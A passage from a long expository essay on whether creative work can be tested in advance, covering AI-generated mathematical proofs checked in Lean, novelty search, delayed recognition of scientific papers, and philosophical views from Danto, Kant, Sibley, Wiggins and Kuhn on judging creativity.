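| The existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics (OpenAI, 26 October) | The claim, but not the 1,147-page proof | A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced before releasing it |
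| The Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, 20 November) | A Lean proof | The Lean and Mathlib communities have certified it |
| Navier–Stokes with no outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November) | A 79-page paper | Nobody outside the team has checked it |

If anything, these results support the claim that nobody can list the outputs in advance, since nobody could have written out the proofs beforehand. But they count against concluding from this that nobody can define success. Bloom defined success for 68 problems he could not solve, and AI systems then met his definition on some of them.

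They also make it harder to say that programmers had hidden the discoveries in the program. No proof of any of the 68 conjectures was known when Epoch set the test, so its models had none to copy. The origin of the Navier–Stokes proof is more contentious. Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Alpöge, and told NPR he believed that OpenAI had been tipped off about their approach. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Lean can't settle this dispute because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

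### Correct, but worth having?

Lean can check a proof that 83 × 97 = 8051 or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it doesn't assess which result is more important. Bloom had to judge which problems were worth solving. He calls his selection "a very personal and subjective judgement", but he made it before he had seen any solutions, and mathematicians can evidently agree in advance that some questions deserve an answer.

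Nobody can be sure in advance that the answer to an unsolved problem will contain important new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small, overlooked change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem. They add that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that Erdős was as celebrated for his questions as for his theorems.

A correct proof may also explain very little. Almost nobody had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said "we really wanted to know why it was true". Alpöge admits that he does not yet fully understand his proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide to it with the help of AI models, but the draft reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. NPR reported similar disappointment with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, which one mathematician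 said "doesn't teach us much" as it stands.

Deutsch's best reply is that his customer asked for an explanation of dark matter, not confirmation that some statement about it was true. For most of history, people could check a mathematical proof only by following it, so they had to understand it to know it was correct. Lean can now check a proof that nobody understands, but no checker can detect when somebody has understood it. People may still come to understand such a proof later. Alpöge expects most of his argument to become unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route, and Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

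### From proofs to novels

Answers are unusually easy to check in mathematics. Researchers can also state the criterion for a new drug before they have the drug, for example that fewer patients die on it than on a placebo. But the check takes years and many patients, and it yields statistical evidence instead of proof. Rare side effects may appear only after doctors have prescribed the drug widely. Researchers can also choose the wrong criterion, much as a mathematician can formalise the wrong statement. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because they assumed this would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than patients on a placebo.

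Physical theories are even harder to check. A program can reject a theory of dark matter that gives the wrong rotation speeds for galaxies, but it cannot safely accept every theory that gives the right ones, because a table of the measured speeds would fit perfectly without explaining anything. Physicists can exclude such a table by asking for predictions of measurements that nobody has made yet, but the telescope or particle accelerator needed for those measurements may not exist for decades. Rival theories may also make the same predictions, leaving physicists to choose between them on grounds such as simplicity.

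A program can check a novel's length, its language and whether the author copied long passages from earlier books. Readers have to judge almost everything that would make the novel good. A rule that captures their judgement might be possible, but nobody has a program that checks a novel's quality the way Lean checks proofs.

### When the right test is a bad guide

Even a perfect test of a finished product may be a poor guide to creating it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm bred the networks. A robot succeeded if it reached the exit.

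In one version, the algorithm favoured the robots that finished closest to the exit. The harder of the two mazes had dead ends near the exit, while the true route first led away from it, so the algorithm kept rewarding robots for going into the dead ends. It found a solution in only 3 of 40 runs, about the same as choosing robots at random, which found one in 4.

Lehman and Stanley then ignored the exit during the search and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new. They scored the novelty of a finishing point x by its average distance from the k nearest points that other robots had reached:

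novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, p₁) + … + dist(x, pₖ)]

Once many robots had stopped in the dead ends, stopping there brought little reward, so the search spread to the rest of the maze. This method, novelty search, solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs.

The result supports Deutsch's suspicion of using objectives to build things, but it gives no reason to doubt their use in testing what has been built, because Lehman and Stanley judged every method by the same fixed criterion, reaching the exit. Novelty search also depends on a good choice of what counts as new. When they opened the maze's outer wall, robots could end up in endless new places outside it, and novelty search did not do significantly better than the ordinary method.

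Since then, developers have had great success with the approach that Deutsch advised them to drop. They give a language model problems whose answers a program can check, let it make many attempts, and adjust it to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rewarded only for correct answers and the required format, went from about 16% to more than 70% on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system on proofs that Lean had accepted. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five human contestants solved.

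These systems probably avoid getting stuck as the robots did for two reasons. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct rather than on how close it seems, so a model gets no reward for an approach that looks promising but fails. The model has also learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it can solve some problems from the start. This matters because the training has no success to reinforce if every attempt at a problem fails, however good the checker is. For the hardest Olympiad problems, AlphaProof generated many variations of each problem and learned from the ones it could solve, which is more like novelty search than like heading straight for the exit.

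Deutsch's advice looks wrong as a general rule for mathematics, where training towards testable objectives has made models much better at finding proofs. He could answer that the models are still working on problems people gave them, and that an AGI would choose its own. This training does not directly reward a model for finding a good question, and it is hard to see how a program could check whether it had found one.

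## Whether creative value is recognised only after the fact

People have sometimes needed decades to decide whether a painting or a theory was any good, whereas a proof checker can confirm a proof within a day. Vincent van Gogh died poor and unknown in 1890, but his paintings now hang in major museums. His French contemporary Ernest Meissonier won prizes at the Paris Salon for small, finely detailed scenes of Napoleon's campaigns, but was relatively obscure by the mid-twentieth century. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* takes this comparison from Robert Weisberg, who used it to show how unreliable judgements of value can be.

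The hindsight claim has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, van Gogh's paintings were already good in 1890 but people were slow to see it, so a better examiner could have given him the right mark at the time. On the strong reading, later events, such as the work of the painters he influenced, helped to make the paintings an achievement. No examiner in 1890, however perceptive, could have given him the right mark in that case, because some of the events that decide it had not happened yet.

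### Danto's chronicler

The American philosopher Arthur Danto gave the best-known account of such facts in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). He imagined a chronicler who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down at once. In 1618 this chronicler records that rebels in Prague have thrown the emperor's officials out of a window. He cannot record that the Thirty Years War has begun, because the fighting has not yet lasted thirty years. He can also record Isaac Newton's birth, but not as the birth of a great scientist.

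Danto called the sentences that the chronicler cannot write "narrative sentences". The definition Haddock quotes in *Danto's Dialectic* says that they refer to at least two events at different times but describe only the earlier one. Haddock adds that such a sentence is true only if the later event happens. The definition covers ordinary events as well as wars and famous births. For example, "The striking of the match caused the lighting of the match" is a narrative sentence, since someone who saw only the striking would not know it was true.

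*What did Danto show?* separates two causes of the chronicler's difficulty. Sometimes the fact is not settled yet, which fits the strong reading of the hindsight claim. When a group of animals splits off from the rest of its population, nobody can say whether a new species has begun, because that depends on what happens over many generations. In other cases the fact is settled but people lack the concept they need to see it, which fits the weak reading. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils. They didn't notice the scored rocks and heaps of debris that a glacier had left there, although Darwin later wrote that the evidence was as plain as the remains of a burnt house.

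A statement that someone founded a field is clearly a narrative sentence. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on pea plants in 1866, and the statement that he founded genetics refers both to that paper and to the geneticists who came later. If a fire had destroyed every copy of the paper before anyone important read it, the statement would be false.

It is less clear whether "is creative" is a narrative description, one whose truth depends on later events. Boden defines a creative idea as new, surprising and valuable. Novelty depends on the past, and surprise on what people expect when they meet the idea, so only value could depend on later events. If an idea's value consists in the effects it goes on to have, then "is creative" is a narrative description. But value might instead be a capacity to have such effects, which an idea can possess even if they never occur, just as a glass is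 fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

The imaginary fire suggests that people usually mean the capacity. The fire would have prevented Mendel from founding anything, but it would be odd to call his work less creative, since he would have done the same experiments and had the same ideas. People have other words for effects, such as "influential" and "revolutionary", and mostly use "creative" to describe the thinking and what came out of it.

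### Mendel's peas

Mendel crossed plants that had yellow seeds with plants that had green ones. All the offspring had yellow seeds, but when he bred from these he got 6,022 yellow seeds and 2,001 green ones, almost exactly three to one. He explained the ratio by supposing that each plant carries two factors for colour and passes on one of them at random. Few scientists took notice of his paper. Mendel died in 1884, and the paper became famous only in 1900, after botanists such as Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns had obtained similar results.

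This looks like a simple case of the weak reading. Mendel published the ratio in 1866, and anyone with a garden and a few years could have tested it. But a test made in good faith could also have failed to reproduce it. Mendel wrote to Carl Nägeli, a leading botanist who worked on hawkweed, and tried the experiments on that plant himself. He did not get the same ratios, because hawkweed usually produces seed without fertilisation, which nobody knew at the time.

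The strong reading may also apply to Mendel. In "Mendel No Mendelian?" (1979), the historian Robert Olby argued that Mendel was mainly interested in whether hybrids could give rise to new species, and was not proposing a general theory of heredity. If Olby is right, readers in 1900 saw a significance in the paper that Mendel had not intended. His explanation of the pea ratios was already an achievement in 1866, but those readers were partly responsible for making it the foundation of genetics.

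### Papers that become famous late

To find out how common delayed recognition is, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, examined 22,379,244 papers from the Web of Science, a large database of publications and the citations between them. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts little attention for years and then suddenly attracts a lot.

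Their measure of delay, B, compares a paper's citations with a straight line drawn from its count in the year of publication to its count in its best year. For each year t up to the best one, they take the amount by which the paper's citations cₜ fall short of the line ℓₜ, divide it by cₜ (or by 1 if there were no citations), and add up the results:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Suppose that nobody cites a paper in its first four years and ten papers cite it in the next.

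| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Straight line | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |

B is then 15. If the paper had received two citations in each of years 1, 2 and 3, B would fall to 4.5, because the shortfalls would be smaller and each would be divided by two. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores 0.

Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption, the way molecules stick to a surface, has the highest score, 11,600. Its citations took off in 2002, as did those of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, now a standard statistical method. Ke and colleagues found no gap in the scores separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is far from exceptional.

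How common delayed recognition is therefore depends on the threshold, which *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) notes is left to the user. The top 1% of papers start at a B of about 33. A paper can reach that if nobody cites it for ten years and eight papers cite it in the eleventh, a far less extreme case than Mendel's. The top 1,000 papers, about one in 22,000, start at about 318, which would take roughly fifty years without a citation and then thirteen in a single year. Papers that do attract many citations usually get most of their credit within three to five years, according to *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016).

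These figures could be too low, because citation counts don't distinguish a good paper that nobody has discovered yet from a bad one. Ke and colleagues also left out nearly 13 million papers in the database that had no citations. Waiting longer does not reliably correct the error. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports his earlier finding that a paper's chance of revival falls rapidly the longer it has gone almost unnoticed.

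But citations can also make recognition look later than it was. The 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete is fourteenth on the list, with an awakening date of 1994, yet Niels Bohr thought it important enough to publish a reply within months. Chemists were also teaching Freundlich's formula long before 2002. The timing also depends on whose citations are counted. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated B separately from citations in papers and citations in patents, and found almost no relation between the two (a correlation of 0.09). Inventors may therefore have noticed a paper early that scientists noticed late, or the other way round.

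Many of the extreme cases became famous when people in another field found a use for them. For about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of the friendships in a karate club that split in two. Few people noticed it for about thirty years, until network scientists began using his data to test programs that find groups within a network.

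Zachary's paper is a good example for the strong reading, since his data could not have been a useful benchmark before there were programs to test on it. Later events added to the value of his work, but they probably did not make Zachary more creative, because he had not foreseen its use as a benchmark and did nothing to bring it about.

### Whether new ideas take longer

If creative work in particular is recognised late, unusual papers should wait longer for recognition than routine ones. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan tested this in *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), using 661,643 research articles from 2001. They treated each journal as a body of knowledge and counted a paper as novel if its references included a pair of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together.

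Some new pairs are more surprising than others, so they weighted each pair by how little the two journals had in common. In their illustration, earlier papers had cited journal 1 together with three other journals 3, 0 and 5 times, and journal 2 together with the same three 6, 2 and 3 times. The similarity of the two journals is the cosine of the angle between these lists:

(3×6 + 0×2 + 5×3) / (√34 × √49) ≈ 0.81

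The new pair therefore adds 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 to the paper's novelty. A pair with nothing in common would add 1. By this measure, 89% of the articles had no novelty.

According to *Bias against novelty in science*, a summary on LSE Blogs, the most novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited during their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers had an advantage only when the researchers counted citations over at least nine years. The most novel papers also did better in other fields than in their own.

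The delay is real, but much shorter than Mendel's. Novelty is also a poor guide to which papers will succeed. According to Social Science Space, the odds of being in the most cited 1% are 40% higher for highly novel papers, which raises the chance from roughly 1 in 100 to 1.4 in 100. Although a program can find new pairs of journals on the day a paper appears, Wang and colleagues excluded trivial combinations by counting a pair only if another paper reused it within three years, so their main measure of novelty relies a little on hindsight.

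### Csikszentmihalyi's view that experts confer creativity

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi applied the strong reading to creativity itself. In the model he set out in the 1980s and in his book *Creativity* (1996), creativity requires a domain, a person and a field. The domain is a body of rules and knowledge, such as botany or oil painting. The person produces something new in it. The field is the experts who decide what to admit to the domain. In painting, they are critics, curators, collectors and teachers. A work is creative only if the field accepts it. Csikszentmihalyi discussed the painter Raphael, whose reputation has risen and fallen, and accepted that Raphael could be creative in one century and not in another.

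This view has some advantages. Many people believe they are unrecognised geniuses, so psychologists who study creativity need some public way to decide whom to include. The view also draws attention to the work of teachers and editors, without whom few new ideas would survive.

The usual objection to Csikszentmihalyi's view, that work is creative only once its field accepts it, is that it makes neglected genius impossible. Mendel would not have been creative when he died, but would have become creative sixteen years later, though his work had not changed. Csikszentmihalyi could reply that people call Mendel a neglected genius only because the field eventually accepted him. That is true, but it explains how people know he was creative, not what made him creative. Similarly, people know about dinosaurs only because palaeontologists dug up their bones, but the digging did not make the dinosaurs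 exist.

The view also has trouble explaining why experts change their minds. The botanists of 1900 admired Mendel's paper for its counts and its explanation, both of which it already contained in 1866. If acceptance by the field is what makes a work creative, the experts who ignored the paper did not overlook any creativity, and those who later praised it did not correct a mistake. The view also leaves open who belongs to the field. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* repeats the psychologist Henry Murray's 1958 question, "Who is to judge the judges?"

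Csikszentmihalyi's view would make creativity easier to test. If the experts' verdict is what makes a work creative, an examiner only has to ask them, although she may have to change the mark when they change their minds. Someone who uses Mendel to show that expert judges can be wrong is relying on the weak reading, and cannot consistently hold Csikszentmihalyi's view as well.

### The same ideas before and after the experiments

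A common weakness of historical cases is that people choose them because the reputations changed. Two studies by Stanford researchers avoid this because experts rated a set of research ideas before anyone knew how the ideas would turn out.

In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text) to each write one idea for a better way of prompting language models. A system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics. A language model then edited all the ideas into the same style, and 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing which ideas were human. The reviewers rated the system's ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones.

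Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the model. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea within that person's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could change details such as the data set but not the proposed method. 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives the average scores out of ten.

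| | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, while the human ideas lost much less or nothing. The difference in losses was statistically significant on every measure. The model's ideas ended up scoring below the human ones, but with only 43 projects that gap could be due to chance.

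Most of the fall seems to have come from evidence that the first reviewers did not have. They often wrote that an idea would be exciting if it worked, whereas the later reviewers could see whether it had. The later reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs once they saw the experiments. Part of the fall came from a change in how six of the model's ideas were evaluated. These ideas called for human participants or experts to judge the results, which impressed some early reviewers, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Removing those six did not change the conclusions.

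The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, since whether a method is new doesn't depend on whether it works. Perhaps the early reviewers mistook ambitious descriptions for new ideas, or the later ones gave lower marks for everything when the results were disappointing. Either would mean experts are unreliable judges even of novelty, the part of creativity that shouldn't require hindsight to assess.

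For most measures, an idea's score before the experiments was only weakly related to its score afterwards. This is good evidence for the weak reading, at least for ideas that nobody has tried out, but it doesn't support the strong reading. Whether a prompting method improves a model's answers depends on how the model behaves, so the experiments revealed the method's value but did not create it. They also took three months rather than thirty-four years. Because the ideas all concerned prompting and came from a model that is now old, the results are little guide to how good current models' ideas are, and probably a better guide to the judges.

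Language models may be poor substitutes for the judges. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which models that reviewed papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts.

### Move 37 and other quick successes

Sometimes people recognise the value of a surprising idea almost at once. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a five-game Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play at that stage. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would choose the move at about 1 in 10,000. Some of the professionals watching thought it was a mistake, but the stone turned out to be well placed as the game went on, and AlphaGo won. Lee later called the move creative.

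Experts could judge Move 37 without waiting for history because the rules of Go already defined winning. The move surprised them, but they agreed on what it was meant to achieve. One win does not prove that every move in it was good, since Lee could have made mistakes, but players can also analyse the position in as much detail as they like. It was already true that afternoon that Move 37 had helped to win the game. "Move 37 changed the way professionals play" is a narrative sentence, which nobody could have known to be true until professionals had played more games.

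Physicists were nearly as quick in 1986, when Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported a ceramic that seemed to conduct electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than any known material. Other laboratories repeated the experiment, and the two men received the Nobel Prize in 1987. Here too, physicists knew beforehand what would count as success, because they had been trying to raise that temperature for decades.

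People can sometimes recognise a discovery's value without first defining success. Wilhelm Röntgen was not looking for a way to photograph bones when he discovered X-rays in late 1895, and no one had set physicists that problem. After he published a picture of the bones in his wife's hand, doctors saw at once what the discovery was good for, and within weeks they were using X-rays to examine patients.

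### Which reading survives

These cases show that the hindsight claim is not true of all creative work. The weak reading is still true of much of it, and how long recognition takes seems to depend largely on how easily people can test the work. Recognition took a few hours for a move in Go and a few months for a prompting method, but it can take a generation for a theory that needs instruments nobody has built or concepts nobody has thought of. Paintings are the hardest case because there is no agreed test for them, and critics' standards may change. If van Gogh taught people a new way of seeing, it is hard to say how much of the paintings' value was already there in 1890.

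The strong reading survives for work that people describe by its effects, such as founding a field, starting a movement or changing how others play. But even for such work, an examiner can state a criterion in advance. A gambler in 1618 could have bet that the war that began that year would last thirty years. The terms of the bet would have been clear, even though nobody yet knew the result. Similarly, an examiner could decide today that a system passes if, fifty years from now, the members of some scientific discipline trace its origin to the system's work. That criterion would be fixed, but it would be useless to anyone who needs the result sooner.

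Missing concepts are a more serious obstacle to writing a criterion, even though they belong to the weak reading. Nobody in 1866 could have bet that Mendel's paper would explain how genes work, because nobody had the concept of a gene. At most, someone could have written down a vaguer prediction, such as that biologists would one day build on the paper.

An examiner who wants to know what a system can do has less reason to worry about the strong reading, because she is asking whether the system can produce ideas as good as Mendel's, not whether anyone will read them. But like the botanists of 1866, she may see the evidence and fail to recognise its value.

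## Whether a rule could separate creative work from the rest

An examiner who wants to avoid the botanists' mistake could try to write down, before she sees any work, what makes work creative. According to the rule claim, she will fail. "New and valuable" is already a rule, but it helps her only if she can recognise value, and the botanists could have recited it while they ignored Mendel's paper. The question is whether she can write a rule that works without her having to recognise value, as a clerk with a ruler and a set square can tell whether a shape is square.

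### Kant on genius

Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), gave the classic argument that no rule can separate creative work from the rest, at least in art. He held that every art presupposes rules, because an artist makes something on purpose rather than by chance. But he also held that nobody can prove by rules that a thing is beautiful. The rule for a beautiful work therefore has to come from the artist's own nature rather than from any existing principle, and Kant calls the talent that supplies it genius.

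Kant requires works of genius to be exemplary as well as original, because there can also be "original nonsense". A work is exemplary if other people can use it as a standard for judging. They gather the rule from the finished work. Another genius may follow the example by breaking free of rules in turn, while less gifted artists turn it into a school with teachable methods.

On this account, critics can often state a rule, but only once the work exists. For example, a music teacher can give her students many rules for harmonising a hymn tune in the style of Bach, because earlier teachers worked them out from Bach's music. An examiner can use those rules to test whether a program writes like Bach, but not whether it could create a style of its own.

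Kant did not extend the argument to science. He thought Newton could show everyone each step from the elements of geometry to his greatest discoveries, whereas Homer could not explain how his ideas came to him. He concluded that even the greatest scientific inventor differs only in degree from a hard-working imitator. This seems unfair to Newton, since Kant compares learning a finished theory with writing a new poem. A student who has followed every step of Newton's book still doesn't know how to discover the next law of physics. The contrast is more convincing as a claim about judging finished work, because physicists can check Newton's derivations by agreed rules and nobody can check the *Iliad* that way.

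Kant also thinks that art can be judged without a rule. The judging falls to taste, which he says restrains genius and makes it orderly, and where the two conflict he would rather sacrifice some of the genius. He accepts that a rule can check a small part of the work, since every art has a mechanical part, such as metre in poetry.

### Sibley on delicate vases

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the British philosopher Frank Sibley argues that no description of an object in terms of features such as colour and shape could guarantee that it is "delicate", "graceful" or "garish". Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale and curved, but seeing that it is delicate takes some taste. Sibley still accepts that the vase is delicate because of its particular colours and curves.

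He compares "delicate" with two other words. A shape is square if and only if it has four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" is looser, since people can keep adding to the list of relevant abilities and no single one is required. But each ability, such as being good at chess, can count only in a person's favour, and with enough of them nobody can deny that the person is intelligent. No number of features is enough to establish that something is delicate. Pale colours, slimness and gentle curves are typical of delicate things, but just as typical of insipid ones. Regular metre may make one poem powerful and another monotonous.

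An examiner may be able to write rules for rejecting work even if she can't write any for accepting it. For example, a painting that consists only of a few pale blue and grey bars cannot be garish, and Sibley says that anyone who thought it might be would not have understood the word. A later article, *Aesthetic Appraisal*, objects to how Sibley describes these negative conditions but agrees that no descriptive properties are sufficient for an aesthetic term to apply.

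In one sense, a rule for picking out delicate pictures must exist. A digital picture is a grid of numbers, so there are only finitely many pictures of a given size, and a person with perfect taste and unlimited time could mark each one as delicate or not. A clerk could then use the completed list as a rule. But nobody could write the list without first judging every picture, so it would not help an examiner who wants a rule in place of judgement.

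Sibley also considers a man without taste who works out rules of thumb from what other people say. He concedes that the man might often be right, but says the man would be guessing, and a slight change in an object could mislead him at any time. A program trained on thousands of critics' verdicts is in much the same position. An examiner might accept guesses that are usually correct, but she would have least reason to trust them on work unlike anything the critics had seen, which is the work she most wants to recognise.

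Sibley's argument supports the rule claim for qualities like delicacy, but it may not cover creativity. He does not discuss the word "creative", and he sets aside verdicts about whether a work is good. He mentions "inventive" and "ingenious" only in passing, as words people use to justify calling someone intelligent. If "creative" belongs with them, his view suggests that a long enough list of achievements could establish beyond question that someone is creative. It suggests the same about intelligence, which would count against the test claim. However, he was writing about people, and an ability can be much weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person, as with a chess program that can do nothing else.

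### When new work changes the standards

Another argument for the rule claim is that transformational work breaks the rules of its field, so an examiner who wrote those rules down beforehand will give it a low mark, and her error may be larger when the work is better.

Whether this follows depends on which rules the work breaks. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins, in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006), separated them when he put Boden's theory into mathematical form. He starts with U, the set of all possible ideas, and adds three sets of rules:

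- R determines which ideas belong to the field. The ideas in U that satisfy R make up its conceptual space, C.
- T is the method by which a particular person or program searches for ideas.
- E determines how valuable an idea is.

An expert organist and a struggling student may both accept the rules of Bach's harmony, so they share R, but the organist has a much better T.

Benzene shows why it matters that R and E are separate. Its molecule has six carbon and six hydrogen atoms. Before Kekulé, R allowed only open chains of carbon, while E was the test of whether a structure explained the chemical evidence. As far as chemists knew, replacing any one of the hydrogen atoms with chlorine gave the same compound. That is hard to explain with most open chains, because an atom near the end is in a different position from one in the middle. A ring, which R excluded, explains it because all six positions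 are alike.

Kekulé changed R to allow rings, and the ring scored better than the chains had on the same E. Now suppose that R stays fixed and E changes, because chemists begin to want a structure that also gives the distances between the atoms. Kekulé's ring had alternating single and double bonds, which should differ in length, but all six bonds in benzene turned out to be equally long. His unchanged structure would therefore score lower on the new E.

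| | Open chain | Kekulé's ring |
|---|---|---|
| Chains only; judged on reactions | Allowed, low mark | Not allowed |
| Rings allowed; judged on reactions | Allowed, low mark | Allowed, high mark |
| Rings allowed; judged on reactions and distances | Allowed, low mark | Allowed, lower mark than before |

An examiner who had written down only E, what work in the field should achieve, before Kekulé's discovery would have passed him, and she would have failed him only if she had also insisted on R, what such work usually looks like. The argument from changing standards therefore works against an examiner who confuses the two. Wiggins concludes that transformational creativity requires E to be independent of R. He calls an idea that breaks R an aberration, and suggests that a field should revise R to include the aberrations that E values.

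But this does not refute the rule claim, because Wiggins assumes that E is a set of rules in a formal language. Kant and Sibley deny that anyone could write such rules for art, and Wiggins does not try to say what they would be. He also leaves open how new ideas change E, which is the harder case for an examiner. Many composers went on writing tonal music after modernism arrived, and on his account that can happen only if people have different versions of E. In *A Framework for Description, Analysis and Comparison of Creative Systems*, Wiggins (2019) later used the framework to describe how art music developed from the tenth century to the twentieth.

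Painting provides clearer cases of E changing. The juries of the Paris Salon valued a smooth finish, and by that standard many Impressionist pictures looked like sketches. The Impressionists eventually persuaded most people to care more about light and colour than finish. An examiner who had fixed the jury's E in advance would have failed those pictures, and it is hard to name a more general standard, accepted by both sides, that would have settled the matter.

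### Kuhn's five values

General standards that outlast a revolution are easier to name in science. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977). A good theory is accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning it leads to new findings. Kuhn agreed with the traditional view that these standards are vital when scientists choose between an established theory and a new rival.

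Thomas Kuhn denied that criteria such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity settle the choice between theories, because each is imprecise and they often conflict. His main example is Copernicus's system, which put the sun instead of the earth at the centre of the planets' motions. It was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with other accepted theories, since a stationary earth was part of the explanation of why stones fall and how water pumps work. Copernicus's system was simpler in only one sense. It needed one circle per planet, where Ptolemy's needed two, to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements, but calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system.

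Accuracy can also support different theories, depending on which facts are considered. The oxygen theory of burning explained how much substances weighed before and after a reaction. The rival phlogiston theory did not, but it explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which of these facts mattered more, and Kuhn thought they could disagree without breaking any standard. In a line Ward quotes, Kuhn writes that such criteria function "not as rules, which determine choice, but as values, which influence it".

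The philosopher Samir Okasha has argued that the difficulty is worse than Kuhn thought, as *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains. Okasha applies a theorem about elections, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved, and treats the values as voters. Suppose that three values rank three theories like this:

- accuracy: A, then B, then C
- simplicity: B, then C, then A
- scope: C, then A, then B

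Suppose three values each rank A, B and C, and A beats B on two of them, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A majority vote then produces no winner. Arrow proved that no other way of combining rankings avoids all such problems if it must handle every possible set of rankings and meet a few conditions that seem reasonable, such as that no single ranking always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem applies when each value, such as accuracy or simplicity, only ranks the theories. If scientists can also say how much more accurate one theory is, and how much simplicity they would give up for that accuracy, they can add up scores, but then somebody has to choose the weights. Anyone can write an algorithm for choosing theories, such as "take the more accurate one, and use simplicity to break ties", but Kuhn argues that reasonable scientists need not accept it.

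A test designer may not need an agreed way to weigh Kuhn's five values for judging theories (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness). If one theory is at least as good as another on all five and better on at least one, it wins whatever positive weights she chooses. Kepler's ellipses were both more accurate and simpler than Copernicus's combinations of circles, so her weights on those two values would not have affected the result. But they would have decided between Copernicus's system and Ptolemy's in 1543, when Copernicus published his. A test can therefore rely on stable values without an agreed algorithm when a new theory is clearly better, but not when the values conflict, as they often do when a revolutionary theory first appears.

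She would also have to decide how accurate a theory must be, and that standard changes as observations improve. Kepler abandoned a model of Mars's orbit because it was wrong by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Ptolemy's observations were too rough to reveal such an error. Fruitfulness raises the problem of hindsight again, since on the day a theory appears, nobody can count the findings it will lead to.

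Kuhn recommended trusting the collective judgement of trained scientists. Critics accused him of reducing science to "mob psychology". He thought they had completely misunderstood him, because the five values give scientists good reasons without dictating a conclusion. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, the philosopher John Norton objects to the word "values" because it suggests that scientists choose their criteria freely and can agree to differ. If he is right, one side in a dispute like the one over phlogiston may be making a mistake about evidence, and a better account of evidence would leave less to scientists' judgement.

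### Written criteria for creative programs

Computer scientists who build creative programs have needed some way to evaluate them, and several have written criteria despite these difficulties. Graeme Ritchie, in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (2007), developed a list that he had first published in 2001. Judges give each output one rating for how typical it is of its kind and another for how good it is, and the criteria are formulas that use these ratings. One of them asks whether enough of the outputs are both untypical and good:

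(number of outputs with typicality below β and value above γ) / (number of outputs) > θ

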